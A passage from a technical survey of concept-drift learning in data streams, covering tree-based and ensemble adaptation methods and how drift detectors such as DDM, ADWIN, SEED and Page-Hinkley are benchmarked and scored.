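Explanations of a deployed model can also become outdated. Local attribution methods split a prediction into a baseline and a contribution from each feature. A loan applicant's score of 0.70 might consist of a baseline of 0.50, plus 0.15 for income and 0.05 for job history. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022) notes that if the model's score for the same applicant later changes, the baseline or at least one contribution must have changed too.

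CDLEEDS uses this fact to find outdated explanations without recalculating them. It looks for changes in the model's output across similar recent examples, which makes it less sensitive to noise than checking one applicant at a time. But contributions can change without affecting the total. If the contribution from income falls to 0.05 and the contribution from job history rises to 0.15, the score is still 0.70, so checking only the score will miss the change. Attributions may also change because the model has trained further on an unchanged concept.

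### When several explanations fit

Correlated features make explanations less reliable. In one of their 2023 experiments, Hinder and colleagues shifted randomly chosen features by three standard deviations and used a random forest's permutation importances to find them. The AUC fell from 1.00 with one shifted feature to 0.67 with five. Each of the five strongly indicates whether a sample came from before or after the shift, so after one is shuffled, the forest can still use the other four.

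Drift also spreads between linked features. Hinder and colleagues generated data from random networks in which some features influence others, and made a few features depend directly on time. In one network, five features depended directly on time, 15 drifted only through their links with others, and five did not drift. The forest's feature importances separated drifting from stable features with an AUC of only 0.64. When the data included only the five direct features, the features that influenced them and the stable ones, the AUC was 0.87.

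More data or a better model can reduce some of these errors, but sometimes the data fits two explanations equally well. For example, the two sensors always matched before the fault and always differed after it. A fault that reversed either sensor's readings would produce exactly this data. Shuffling either sensor's readings reduces the model's accuracy to chance, so both sensors get the same importance. Counterfactuals can't distinguish them either, because changing either reading in a matching pair produces an equally close example from after the fault. To find the broken sensor, an engineer would have to check one of them against a working gauge.

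## Models and ensembles that adapt

A drift alarm helps only if the learner acts on it. A system with one model can discard the model, replace it with one that is already training, or repair only the part that is out of date. A system with several models can also change how much weight it gives each one.

### Resetting, replacing or repairing one model

The simplest response to drift is to discard the model and train a new one. Suppose a drift raises a model's error rate from 10% to 30%, and a new model makes 80 extra mistakes before its error rate settles at 10%. The old model would make 20 extra mistakes per 100 examples, so resetting results in fewer mistakes in total after 400 examples. If the alarm was false, resetting adds 80 mistakes with no later improvement to offset them.

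Training the replacement early reduces this problem. A "background learner" trains on each new example from the warning level onward, while the old model still makes the predictions. Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023), in *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams*, point out that a very sharp drift leaves little time between warning and alarm, so the background learner may not get a representative sample. In the DDM case with 1,000 stable examples, the replacement would take over after training on only about 50.

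Local repair keeps the parts of the model that still work. Decision trees suit this approach because each branch handles its own region of the input space. When the ferry timetable changes, the courier company's tree can regrow the branch for island parcels and leave the others unchanged.

### How a Hoeffding tree grows

A decision tree puts each example through a series of tests, such as whether a message contains the word "lottery", until the example reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Classic methods choose every test by examining the whole dataset, which a stream never provides. The Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* in 2000, chooses each test from a sample just large enough to make the choice reliable.

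Each leaf counts how often each feature value occurs with each label. From these counts the algorithm calculates every feature's information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that the feature removes. It splits the leaf on the best feature once that feature's gain exceeds the runner-up's by more than

ε = √( R² · ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of examples at the leaf, δ is the permitted risk of choosing the wrong feature, and R is the range of the measure, which is 1 for information gain with two labels.

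Suppose half the messages at a leaf are spam. Splitting on one feature would give two equal groups with 85% and 15% spam, an information gain of 0.39 bits. Splitting on another would give two equal groups with 80% and 20% spam, a gain of 0.28 bits. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the value in most of Domingos and Hulten's experiments, about 640 messages must reach the leaf before it splits on the first feature. If the gains differed by only 0.02 bits, it would take about 20,000.

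Waiting that long makes little sense when both features are almost equally good. VFDT, Domingos and Hulten's implementation, therefore treats them as tied and splits once ε falls below a threshold. With their threshold of 0.05, this happens after about 3,200 examples. In one experiment, VFDT grew about 8,000 nodes and reached 86.9% accuracy with this rule, but grew only 65 nodes and reached 72.9% without it.

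Domingos and Hulten also compare the Hoeffding tree with a tree that chooses every test using unlimited data. They prove that the expected share of examples that take different paths through the two trees is at most δ/p, where p is the chance that an example reaching any given level ends in a leaf there. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and p = 1%, this bound is one example in 100,000.

The proof treats information gain as an average over examples, which is only roughly true, and it covers only one test per leaf. As Bifet and Gavaldà note in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, a leaf that tests repeatedly should use a smaller δ. The proof also assumes that the distribution never changes, which is a bigger limitation here. After a drift, the leaves of a Hoeffding tree keep updating their counts and can split further, but the tree never reconsiders a split it has already made. If the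 split at the root stops being useful, the tree has to learn the new concept separately under each of the root's branches.

### Swapping branches in CVFDT and HAT

Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001) addressed this problem with CVFDT, the Concept-adapting Very Fast Decision Tree. It keeps a sliding window of examples, adds each new example to the counts along its path and subtracts the oldest. Bifet and Gavaldà describe the rest of the procedure, with its default settings:

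1. Every 10,000 examples, CVFDT checks whether each node's test is still the best one.
2. Where another test now looks better, it starts an alternate subtree with that test and trains it on the next 9,000 examples.
3. It compares the two subtrees on the following 1,000 examples and keeps the more accurate one.

The comparison gives some protection against false alarms, because a needless alternate subtree replaces the old branch only if it performs better. The fixed schedule is a weakness because, if the concept changes just after a check, the old branch stays in use for at least 20,000 more examples.

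Bifet and Gavaldà's Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (HAT) adapts without a fixed schedule. Its main version replaces every count with an ADWIN window, so each statistic drops old data at its own pace. When a window detects a change, HAT immediately starts an alternate subtree at that node, and it swaps the subtrees as soon as there is evidence that the new one is better.

Bifet and Gavaldà tested both methods on artificial data in which every positive label became negative, and vice versa, at regular intervals.

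| Examples between reversals | Error of CVFDT with its best window | Error of HAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49.9% | 41.3% |
| 10,000 | 39.5% | 30.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.6% | 21.4% |

This test put CVFDT at a disadvantage because it checked its splits only every 20,000 examples in these experiments. On milder drifts, HAT did about as well as CVFDT with the best of three window lengths. But the best length varied with the speed of change, and a CVFDT user would have to guess it. HAT took about four times as long to run as CVFDT.

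HAT also has a guarantee on how quickly it reacts to an abrupt change. Suppose a fresh tree would need t examples of the new concept to choose its first test, and each feature has V values. With high probability, HAT will start an alternate tree with that same first test within 20 · V² · t · log(tV) examples after the change. For yes/no features and t = 1,000, this is about 600,000 examples. Bifet and Gavaldà call the bound a large overestimate, since HAT reacted much faster in their experiments.

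Evidence is mixed on whether local repair beats a full reset. In Aguiar and Cano's artificial streams, replacing individual branches clearly worked better than retraining the whole tree. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real or partly real streams, where HAT was more accurate than a plain Hoeffding tree on nine and tied on two. But a plain tree that restarted after each DDM alarm beat HAT on six streams and lost on four. The gap was widest on photographs of buildings near Venice's Rialto Bridge, where the reset tree reached 41.5% accuracy and HAT 29.3%. Changing daylight alters the whole image, so HAT may have few accurate branches to keep.

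### Ensembles that learn from successive chunks

A single tree is also unstable, because a few different early examples can change its first test and so the rest of the tree. Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues report in *DFDT* that researchers have largely moved to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Most ensembles of trees still use plain VFDT trees. Repairing individual trees matters less when the ensemble can drop an outdated one.

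SEA, the streaming ensemble algorithm that Street and Kim published in 2001, cuts the stream into chunks of equal size and trains one model on each. Every model has one vote. Once the ensemble is full, a new model can replace a weak one. SEA doesn't need a detector because new models gradually outnumber the old, but this can take a long time. With 25 trees and chunks of 500 examples, trees trained after an abrupt drift don't reach a majority until the thirteenth chunk, 6,500 examples later.

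The accuracy-weighted ensemble speeds this up by giving each model a weight that depends on the latest chunk:

weight = (squared error of random guessing) − (squared error of the model)

A model's squared error on one example is (1 − q)², where q is the probability it gave to the true label. With two equally common labels, random guessing has an error of 0.25. A model that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.01, so its weight is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. An outdated model that gives it 0.4 has an error of 0.36, which is worse than guessing, so the ensemble ignores it. The newest model has already trained on the latest chunk, so the ensemble has to estimate its error by cross-validation within that chunk.

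An ensemble of this kind can drop 24 outdated models after one chunk of the new concept, but only once that chunk is complete. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues note that smaller chunks shorten the wait but give less accurate models in stable periods. Short windows involve the same trade-off.

### Dynamic Weighted Majority

The weighted majority algorithm, from 1994, works one example at a time. It begins with a fixed set of models, or "experts", each with a weight of 1, and cuts an expert's weight, for instance by half, whenever it makes a mistake. If none of the experts suits the new concept, reweighting them will not help much. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, let the set itself change. Their method, DWM, processes an example as follows:

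1. The experts vote, and the label with the most total weight wins.
2. Each expert that was wrong has its weight multiplied by β, usually 0.5.
3. DWM rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then removes experts whose weight is below a threshold θ.
4. If the ensemble as a whole was wrong, DWM adds a new expert with a weight of 1.
5. All the experts train on the example.

In this example, the spam filter's owner has just stopped wanting newsletters. Experts A and B learned the old rule and have weights of 1 and 0.25. To keep the example short, θ is 0.1.

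| Message and true label | Weight for "spam" | Weight for "not spam" | Ensemble | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter, spam | 0 | 1.25 (A, B) | wrong | A 1, B 0.25, C 1 |
| 2. Personal note, not spam | 1 (C) | 1.25 (A, B) | right | A 1, B 0.25, C 0.5 |
| 3. Newsletter, spam | 0.5 (C) | 1.25 (A, B) | wrong | A 1, B 0.25, C 1, D 1 |
| 4. Newsletter, spam | 2 (C, D) | 1.25 (A, B) | right | A 0.5, B 0.125, C 1, D 1 |
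| 5. Newsletter, spam | 2 (C, D) | 0.625 (A, B) | right | A 0.25, C 1, D 1 |

After the first message, the weights of A and B fall to 0.5 and 0.125, and rescaling restores them to 1 and 0.25. DWM then adds expert C, which has seen only a single spam message, so it also classifies the personal note as spam and loses half its weight. The ensemble misclassifies the third message too, and DWM adds D. From the fourth message on, the new experts outvote the old ones. The fifth message lowers B's weight to 0.0625, below the threshold, so DWM removes B. A also trains on these newsletters, but it has seen so many legitimate ones that its prediction hasn't changed yet.

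If DWM acted on every mistake, it would add many needless experts when the stream is noisy. It therefore updates the weights and adds or removes experts only on every p-th example. The defaults in scikit-multiflow are p = 50 and θ = 0.01. If an expert is wrong at every such check while the best expert is right, its weight drops below 0.01 after seven checks, or 350 examples.

Kolter and Maloof tested DWM on 30 datasets. It tracked changing concepts better than methods that revised one model, relearned from stored examples or gave every expert an equal vote. On 26 datasets without drift, it had no advantage over a single model but did no worse overall.

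### Learn++.NSE and the weight of recent error

DWM permanently deletes experts that do badly for a while. Learn++.NSE, which Elwell and Polikar published in 2011, keeps them all. It trains a new model on every chunk and measures the error ε of every existing model on that chunk, counting any error above 50% as 50%. It then converts each error into a ratio and averages the ratios over time, with more emphasis on recent chunks:

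β = ε / (1 − ε), and weight = ln(1 / average β)

A model that is wrong half the time has a β of 1 and a weight of 0, so it stays in the pool but has no influence. Suppose a weather model was trained last winter and had an error of 50% all summer. When winter returns, its error falls to 10%, which gives a β of 0.11. If the last three chunks, newest first, count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the average, the model's weight is 0.76 after the first winter chunk, 1.61 after the second and 2.20 after the third. The ensemble can therefore reuse last winter's model without detecting that winter has returned.

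The drawback of Learn++.NSE is that its pool of models never stops growing. At one chunk a day, it has 3,650 models after ten years and has to run all of them on every new chunk.

### Bagging on a stream

Bagging makes models differ by training each on a different random sample of the same data. On a fixed dataset of n examples, each model's sample consists of n random draws with replacement, so an example may appear several times or not at all. In a large dataset, the number of times an example appears in a sample follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1. Online bagging uses this fact to avoid storing the data. When an example arrives, each model draws k from the same distribution and trains on the example k times. k is 0 about 37% of the time, 1 about 37% of the time, and 2 or more about 26% of the time.

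Online bagging has no way to drop outdated models. As Bifet, Holmes and colleagues explain in *Improving Adaptive Bagging Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, ADWIN bagging uses a change detector to decide when to discard a model that performs badly. Leveraging bagging, a successor, also changes how many times each model trains on an example. This number is drawn from a Poisson distribution, and leveraging bagging raises the average from 1 to 6. A model then skips only one example in 400, and the number of repetitions varies more from model to model.

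The higher average makes Hoeffding trees grow faster but weakens their statistical basis. Common implementations count an example with k = 6 as six examples in the formula for ε, although six copies of an example contain no more evidence than one. The leaf that needed 640 messages would therefore split after about 107 different ones.

### Forests with and without detectors

The Adaptive Random Forest (ARF, 2017) combines several of these ideas. It trains Hoeffding trees with Poisson sampling and limits each leaf to a random subset of the features, which makes the trees differ more. Each tree has a sensitive detector for warnings and a stricter one for alarms. When a warning occurs, ARF starts a background tree, which replaces the old one if an alarm follows. Trees that have performed better recently get more weight in the vote.

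With ten trees, the forest starts adapting when the first detector raises an alarm. If the ten delays were independent and memoryless, the first alarm would take a tenth as long on average as a single tree's. Minato and colleagues found that ARF's first swap took at most a quarter as long as a single HAT's when the error rate jumped by 14 percentage points, and about an eighth as long when it jumped by 33. The trees' delays are not independent because they learn from the same stream.

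More detectors also mean more false alarms. When Minato and colleagues ran the detectors at every step, their ten-tree forest replaced a tree about once every 170 examples, even without drift. A single model that reset so often would be useless, but in the forest the other nine trees keep voting while the new one learns.

The swaps contributed little to recovery when Minato and colleagues replayed simulated drifts with parts of ARF switched off. Ordinary learning in the leaves of the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, the first swap removed 0.7% and later swaps removed 0.6%. The simulated drifts moved a straight boundary between two classes sideways, and trees can follow such a shift by relabelling and splitting their leaves. Swaps might matter more when a drift makes the tests near the top of a tree useless.

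Aggregated Mondrian Forests (AMF) have no drift detectors. Each tree splits the input space at random, without using the labels, so none of its splits were chosen to fit a concept that has since changed. Every node stores label counts, and the forest predicts by averaging over all the smaller trees that pruning could produce. The weight of each smaller tree shrinks exponentially with its total past loss, so a tree whose loss is 5 units higher than another's has about 1/150 of the other's weight. AMF discards nothing, but it still adapts because new examples keep dividing the space into smaller cells, and the smallest cells contain few old labels.

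Gower-Winter and colleagues found that ARF was more accurate than AMF on six of 11 streams and less accurate on the other five. ARF's accuracy was 71.4% and AMF's was 67.2% on the insect stream with abrupt temperature changes, while AMF reached 82.8% and ARF 72.8% on the Rialto photographs. Both did far better than HAT on most of the streams, so using many trees helped more than adding drift detectors to a single tree.

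### Reusing models when a concept returns

When ARF replaces a tree, it loses what that tree had learned. If the old concept returns, the forest has to learn it again. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by storing old models in a "concept history". After an alarm, such a system has to identify which stored concept, if any, matches the current one.

Some systems compare how models behave. Under "conceptual equivalence", two models that make similar predictions over a period count as describing the same concept. The Concept Profiling Framework (CPF) uses this idea to store a new model only if no stored one behaves like it, and it removes models that are rarely reused. Other systems compare data. The Recurring Concept Drifts framework (RCD) stores a sample with each model and, after a drift, compares those samples with the incoming data. A third kind, which includes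 RePro and GraphPool, records how often each concept has followed each other one, so it can predict, for example, that the weekend pattern will follow the weekday one.

A wrong match can be worse than no match, because the system relies on an unsuitable model instead of learning. Conceptual equivalence is risky when models disagree only on rare inputs. If one message in thirty is a newsletter, spam filters from before and after the owner's change of mind about newsletters could still agree on 97% of messages. A system that merges models with more than 95% agreement would treat them as one concept, although they classify every newsletter differently. Comparing inputs fails when only the labelling rule changes back, for example if the hospital returned to its old guideline for high blood pressure.

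The risk of a false match grows with the number of stored models. Suppose a system stores 20 models, each of which would be right on 70% of a new concept, and compares them on the latest 30 labelled examples. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 86% by luck. The system may then reuse that model when it should train a new one. A larger sample would help, but collecting it delays the decision.

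Even when a stored model matches the right concept, it may be out of date, since this winter's weather differs somewhat from last winter's. CPF stores only the original version of each model. It did very well on artificial streams whose concepts returned unchanged, but it did not outperform RCD on real-world data. A later version, ECPF, also saves the updated copy after each reuse, so a stored model can change along with its concept.

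A system that can identify the current context sometimes doesn't need stored descriptions of old concepts. Kolter and Maloof describe a 1997 system, MetaL(B), that finds features which identify the context, such as the season, and learns only from examples with the same context. It often beat FLORA4, a later program in the FLORA family that reuses stored descriptions, even though MetaL(B) relearned its concepts every time.

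### Forgetting too much or too little

A learner that adapts easily also forgets easily, a conflict researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. Gower-Winter and colleagues distinguish between adding new examples to the training data, which keeps the model current, and dropping old ones, which removes outdated information but can also remove information that is still valid.

Suppose the courier company has records of 20,000 parcels from before the ferry timetable changed, 1,000 of them to the islands, and 200 from after, about ten of them to the islands. A full reset would leave the model only about 190 mainland parcels to learn from, although the 19,000 older ones are still valid. Keeping everything would mix the ten or so new island parcels with 1,000 outdated ones. The best training set would omit only those 1,000.

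CD3, a 1999 method that Kolter and Maloof describe, is designed to forget selectively in this way. It marks stored examples as "current" and the latest batch as "new", then trains a decision tree with this mark as an extra feature. The mark helps predict the label only where the labels have changed, so the tree splits on it there, and the paths for "current" examples describe rules that no longer hold. CD3 deletes the stored examples that match those rules.

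Selective forgetting needs evidence about each region, and that evidence accumulates slowly for small regions. For example, ten new island parcels are too few to show that the model's error rate there has risen from 10% to 30%. Until more parcels arrive, the system risks either keeping outdated examples or discarding good ones.

### Treating the latest labels as correct

All these methods assume that incoming labels are correct and that the model should follow them. This assumption shows in Kolter and Maloof's definition of concept drift as a change from one set of "legitimate" labels to another. Neither DWM nor any of the other algorithms checks whether a label is legitimate.

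Adaptive models tolerate scattered labeling mistakes. Bifet and Gavaldà added about 10% random label noise to one set of artificial streams, and the error of their Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (HAT) stayed between about 15% and 17%, most of it due to the noise. Random mistakes follow no consistent pattern, so they seldom look like a new rule.

Systematic mistakes do agree with one another. Suppose the five labels in the DWM example came from a rival shop filing false spam reports, and the owner still wanted the newsletters. DWM would go through the same steps and remove expert B, which was right about the newsletters. The ensemble's prequential error would also fall, because it is measured against the same false labels. In the factory, a faulty laboratory gauge that rejected sound parts would likewise train the camera system to reject them. To tell such a fault from a real change in the metal,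 the factory needs information from outside the stream, such as a second laboratory's measurements of the same parts.

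## How detectors are tested and what the tests show

To judge whether an alarm is right, a researcher needs to know when the stream drifted. Real streams rarely include this information, and the artificial streams that do are much simpler than real data. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, and the choice of method affects which detectors look best.

### Streams with known drift times

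*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 150 papers from two decades and found that the field relied on about 15 real-world datasets. For most of these, nobody knows whether or when drift occurred. One popular dataset consists of poker hands, which come from a shuffled deck and so can't drift. In another, the New South Wales electricity data, price rises and falls come in long runs, so always predicting the previous label is right 85.3% of the time. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent, is right only 81.2% of the time on this data when it adapts after DDM's alarms. A method can therefore score well here without adapting well to drift.

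With so few datasets, the choice of which to use can determine which detector looks better. Souza and colleagues compared DDM with CUSUM by the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier. DDM looked better on data about forest cover, gases and ozone, and CUSUM on data about room sensors, airlines and poker.

To know when drift occurred, they recorded insects at controlled temperatures and arranged the recordings into 11 streams, including the insect stream that Lukats and colleagues used. That stream has five abrupt drifts, and DDM raised 5 alarms on it, Page-Hinkley 6, ADWIN 7, STEPD 28 and ECDD 90. STEPD detected all five drifts but also raised alarms in stable periods. Another stream has 905,145 recordings in random order, so it has no drift. DDM raised 3 alarms on it, Page-Hinkley 52, ADWIN 237, STEPD 444 and ECDD none.

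With artificial data generators, testers know exactly when drift occurs. The SEA generator, for example, draws three random numbers, adds two of them and sets the label by comparing the sum with a threshold. The threshold jumps when the concept changes. *CaDrift* (2026) points out that most generators use simple functions and produce independent examples, without the dependence over time that real streams have.

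An artificial drift may also have hardly any effect. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) tested seven data generators and found that drift barely changed a classifier's accuracy in two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL. Komorniczak created those drifts by restarting the generator with a new random seed, which may have left the labelling rule unchanged.

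### Scoring a list of alarms

Suppose a stream of 20,000 examples drifts abruptly at examples 5,000, 12,000 and 17,000. A detector raises alarms at 2,000, 5,300, 5,600, 9,000, 12,700 and 18,500. To score the detector, the researcher has to choose an acceptance window, the period after a drift in which an alarm counts as detecting that drift.

With a window of 1,000 examples, the alarms at 5,300 and 12,700 are detections, and the one at 5,600 is a repeat. The other three are false. The drift at 17,000 counts as missed because the alarm at 18,500 came too late. With a window of 2,000, that alarm counts as a detection.

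| Measure | Meaning | Window of 1,000 | Window of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between false alarms | average gap between one false alarm and the next | 8,250 | 7,000 |
| Mean detection delay | average wait from a drift to its first alarm | 500 | 833 |
| Missed-detection rate | share of drifts with no alarm in their window | 33% | 0% |
| Mean time ratio | time between false alarms ÷ delay × share of drifts detected | 11.0 | 8.4 |
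| Precision | share of alarms that fall in a window | 50% | 67% |
| Recall | correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + missed drifts) | 75% | 100% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The wider window improves precision, recall and F1 but worsens the mean time ratio, because the late detection raises the average delay. Komorniczak notes another defect in the ratio. The time between false alarms is undefined when there are fewer than two, so the most reliable detectors get no score.

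Repeated alarms are another source of disagreement. The recall in the table counts the alarm at 5,600 as a second success, although it adds no new detection. "Episode recall" counts each drift once, which gives 67% for the shorter window. Iovine and colleagues leave repeats out altogether and combine the remaining results into one score between 0 and 1:

M₁ = (share of drifts detected) · (1 − share of alarms that are false) · (1 − delay / window)

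For the window of 1,000, this is 0.67 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.13. For the window of 2,000, it is 0.35.

Two of the measures that Komorniczak reviews need no window. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift (here 1,517 examples), and D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm (here 833). Their weakness is that a false alarm shortly before a drift counts as close to it, although the alarm can't have been a response to that drift.

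### Fourteen detectors on seven real datasets

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues combined real data with known drift times in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which they presented at the KDD conference in August 2026. They shuffled each of seven real datasets to remove any drift it already contained, then injected a drift at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They used four kinds of drift:

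- **Feature filtering** drops every example in which one randomly chosen feature is above its median.
- **Feature permutation** puts the features in a different order, as if someone had mixed up the sensor cables.
- **Class prior drift** randomly drops examples of one class, which makes that class rarer.
- **A label swap** gives all examples of one class the label of another and leaves the inputs unchanged.

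Each drift had an abrupt and a gradual version. In the gradual version, the share of altered examples rose steadily over 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset, and the acceptance window extended for the same number of examples after the drift ended. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and drift, with a Hoeffding tree as the classifier and labels that arrived immediately.

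Before testing a detector on one dataset, they also tuned it by trying 30 random settings on the other six and keeping the settings with the best F1. This protects against settings that suit only one stream.

The table gives average ranks by F1 for abrupt drift, where 1 is best and 14 is worst. The Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector (ABCD) can monitor either the classifier's errors or the input features, and ABCD(X) is the version that monitors the features.

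| Detector | Label swap | Class prior | Feature permutation | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| ABCD | 3.6 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Page-Hinkley | 10.1 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| ABCD(X) | 13.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 12.7 |

ABCD(X) had an F1 of 0.98 on feature permutation and 0.00 on label swaps, which no test on the inputs can detect. It also scored only 0.02 on feature filtering, even though filtering does change the inputs. Filtering is a "zoom-in" drift, in which all the remaining examples are of familiar kinds. Permutation produces new combinations of values, which probably makes it much easier to detect. A detector that monitors inputs can therefore miss virtual drift as well as real drift.

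The ranks also don't show how low most of the scores were. SEED was nearly always the best detector of abrupt label swaps, but its average F1 on them was only 0.37. On gradual label swaps, its recall was 59% and its precision 23%, so about three in four alarms were false. GMA, which monitors a fading average of the errors, had the best average rank on gradual feature filtering. It detected every drift, but about 13 of every 14 alarms were false.

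Precision was low partly because each trial had only one drift. Suppose a detector raises one alarm for every drift and one false alarm per 20,000 examples. In a stream of 100,000 examples with one drift, about one alarm in six is correct, and F1 is 0.29. If the same stream has five drifts, half the alarms are correct and F1 is 0.67. F1 scores from studies with different drift rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same detector.

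Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, but not SEED's. STEPD's good results depended heavily on tuning, so it may not achieve its ranks in the table with default settings.

### How the classifier changes the ranking

A detector that monitors errors depends on the classifier that makes them. Iovine and colleagues illustrated this in November 2026 with an artificial stream that drifts gradually. They paired three detectors with three classifiers and calculated the mean time ratio, where higher is better.

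| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best detector with naive Bayes and by far the worst with a Hoeffding tree, mainly because its false alarms came about 238,000 examples apart with naive Bayes and about 1,400 apart with the tree. Even with naive Bayes, DDM missed about two-thirds of the drifts, so its winning ratio of 29.6 is less impressive than it looks. The published figures fit a stream with nine drifts, of which DDM detected three. In that case, one more detection with the same delay would have raised the ratio to about 39.

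DDM missed nearly 80% of the drifts when paired with the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree. The tree itself adapts to drift, which may have brought the error back down before enough errors had accumulated to trigger an alarm.

Cerqueira and colleagues also tested the detectors with different classifiers, using label swaps in the electricity data. They concluded that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same, but their figures include large exceptions. The weighted version of HDDM had the highest F1 of 12 detectors with an Adaptive Random Forest (0.62) but came eighth with naive Bayes (0.22). Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble in which each model trains more on examples that earlier models got wrong.

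To limit the classifier's influence on their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues designed a very simple one, the Sliding Heatmap. It divides the input space into a grid, stores the cell and label of each of the latest W examples, and predicts the most common label in the new input's cell. Once W examples have arrived after an abrupt drift, it holds no examples from the old concept, so they also used W as the acceptance window. They tested 10 detectors at default settings on 16 insect and artificial streams, with nine combinations of window length and grid size.

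No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the largest share of drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms, as were SEED and RDDM. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow. SEED's M₁ score varied relatively little between the nine versions of the classifier, while DDM's varied more.

The Sliding Heatmap makes the comparison more uniform, but its errors may be a poor guide to drift when there are many features. The insect data has 33 features, so even two intervals per feature would give more than 8 billion cells, and many inputs could fall in a cell with no stored examples. If the neighbouring cells are empty too, the Sliding Heatmap's predictions are random, and their accuracy doesn't fall after a drift. Iovine and colleagues compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier on eight insect streams, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was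 more accurate on all eight.

### A comparison based on predictions

In a paper published in June 2026, Khan and Sadaoui compared 11 single detectors and four ensembles on six artificial and two real streams. They used default settings and retrained a naive Bayes classifier or a Hoeffding tree after each alarm. They scored the classifier's predictions by AUC but did not score the timing of the alarms, although they knew when drift occurred in the artificial streams.

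Most of the single detectors did about equally well on this score. With naive Bayes, nine of the 11 had an AUC of 0.75 on the electricity data and 0.80 on network traffic data. On four artificial streams, named Sine and Mixed, nearly all the scores were between 0.47 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. The exception was FTDD, a relative of STEPD that always uses Fisher's exact test. It reached 0.78 with a Hoeffding tree on the abrupt Sine stream, but only 0.38 with naive Bayes on the network data. Because so many different detectors led to similar scores, their alarms probably made little difference to the classifier.

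The ensembles did much better. The Adaptive Random Forest averaged 0.94 on both abrupt and gradual artificial drift, and an updated form of the accuracy-weighted ensemble averaged 0.88 on the two real streams. But an ensemble differs from a single classifier in much more than its detector, so these results are little help in choosing a detector.

### Why gradual drift looks harder

Cerqueira and colleagues found gradual drift harder to detect than abrupt drift, as did Iovine and colleagues. In the KDD study, ADWIN's recall on feature permutation was 55% for abrupt drift and 10% for gradual drift. In Khan and Sadaoui's tests, FTDD's average AUC with a Hoeffding tree was also lower for gradual drift (0.58) than for abrupt drift (0.69), but most of the other detectors scored about the same on both.

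The size of the difference depends on the scoring. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it comes during a gradual drift or in the usual period after it. This doubles the length of the window on their real datasets, so a random alarm is twice as likely to count as correct. F1 on those datasets was still mostly lower for gradual drift. But when they tested 12 detectors on three artificial streams, F1 was higher for gradual drift in 32 of the 36 comparisons, perhaps partly because of the longer window.

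### The conflicting results for Page-Hinkley

The benchmarks disagree most clearly about Page-Hinkley. Its average rank in the KDD study was between 9.7 and 13.1 in all eight combinations of drift type and speed. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that it has fundamental limitations, because it did badly with both default and tuned settings. Iovine and colleagues, however, found that its M₁ score was competitive because it raised few false alarms.

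The classifier is a likely cause. Page-Hinkley compares current errors with the average of all errors so far, and a Hoeffding tree keeps improving on a stable stream. If the tree's error rate has fallen from 40% to 20% and its average so far is 28%, a drift that raises the rate to 27% still leaves it below the average, so Page-Hinkley's sum doesn't grow. The Sliding Heatmap stops accumulating examples once its window is full, so its normal error rate is steadier. Page-Hinkley's F1 of 0.78 with OzaBoost is also evidence against a fundamental limitation in the detector.

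The tuning in the KDD study may have put Page-Hinkley at a further disadvantage. Common implementations multiply its sum by a fading factor α at every step. Since each example adds less than 1, the sum stays below 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, this limit is 10, but the lowest alarm threshold tried was 30. The detector could therefore never raise an alarm with three of the six values of α tried (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9). This can't fully explain Page-Hinkley's poor results, because it also did badly with the default settings.

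Shuffling tends to favour more sensitive detectors because it breaks up the clusters of mistakes that would cause false alarms in a real stream. SEED and STEPD might therefore lose some of their lead if the data kept its original order. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling removes any temporal structure.

The choice between F1 and M₁ probably matters less. Suppose a cautious detector finds half the drifts, with a delay of half the window, and raises no false alarms. A sensitive one finds every drift with a delay of a tenth of the window, but 80% of its alarms are false. The cautious detector scores higher on both measures, with 0.67 against 0.33 on F1 and 0.25 against 0.18 on M₁.

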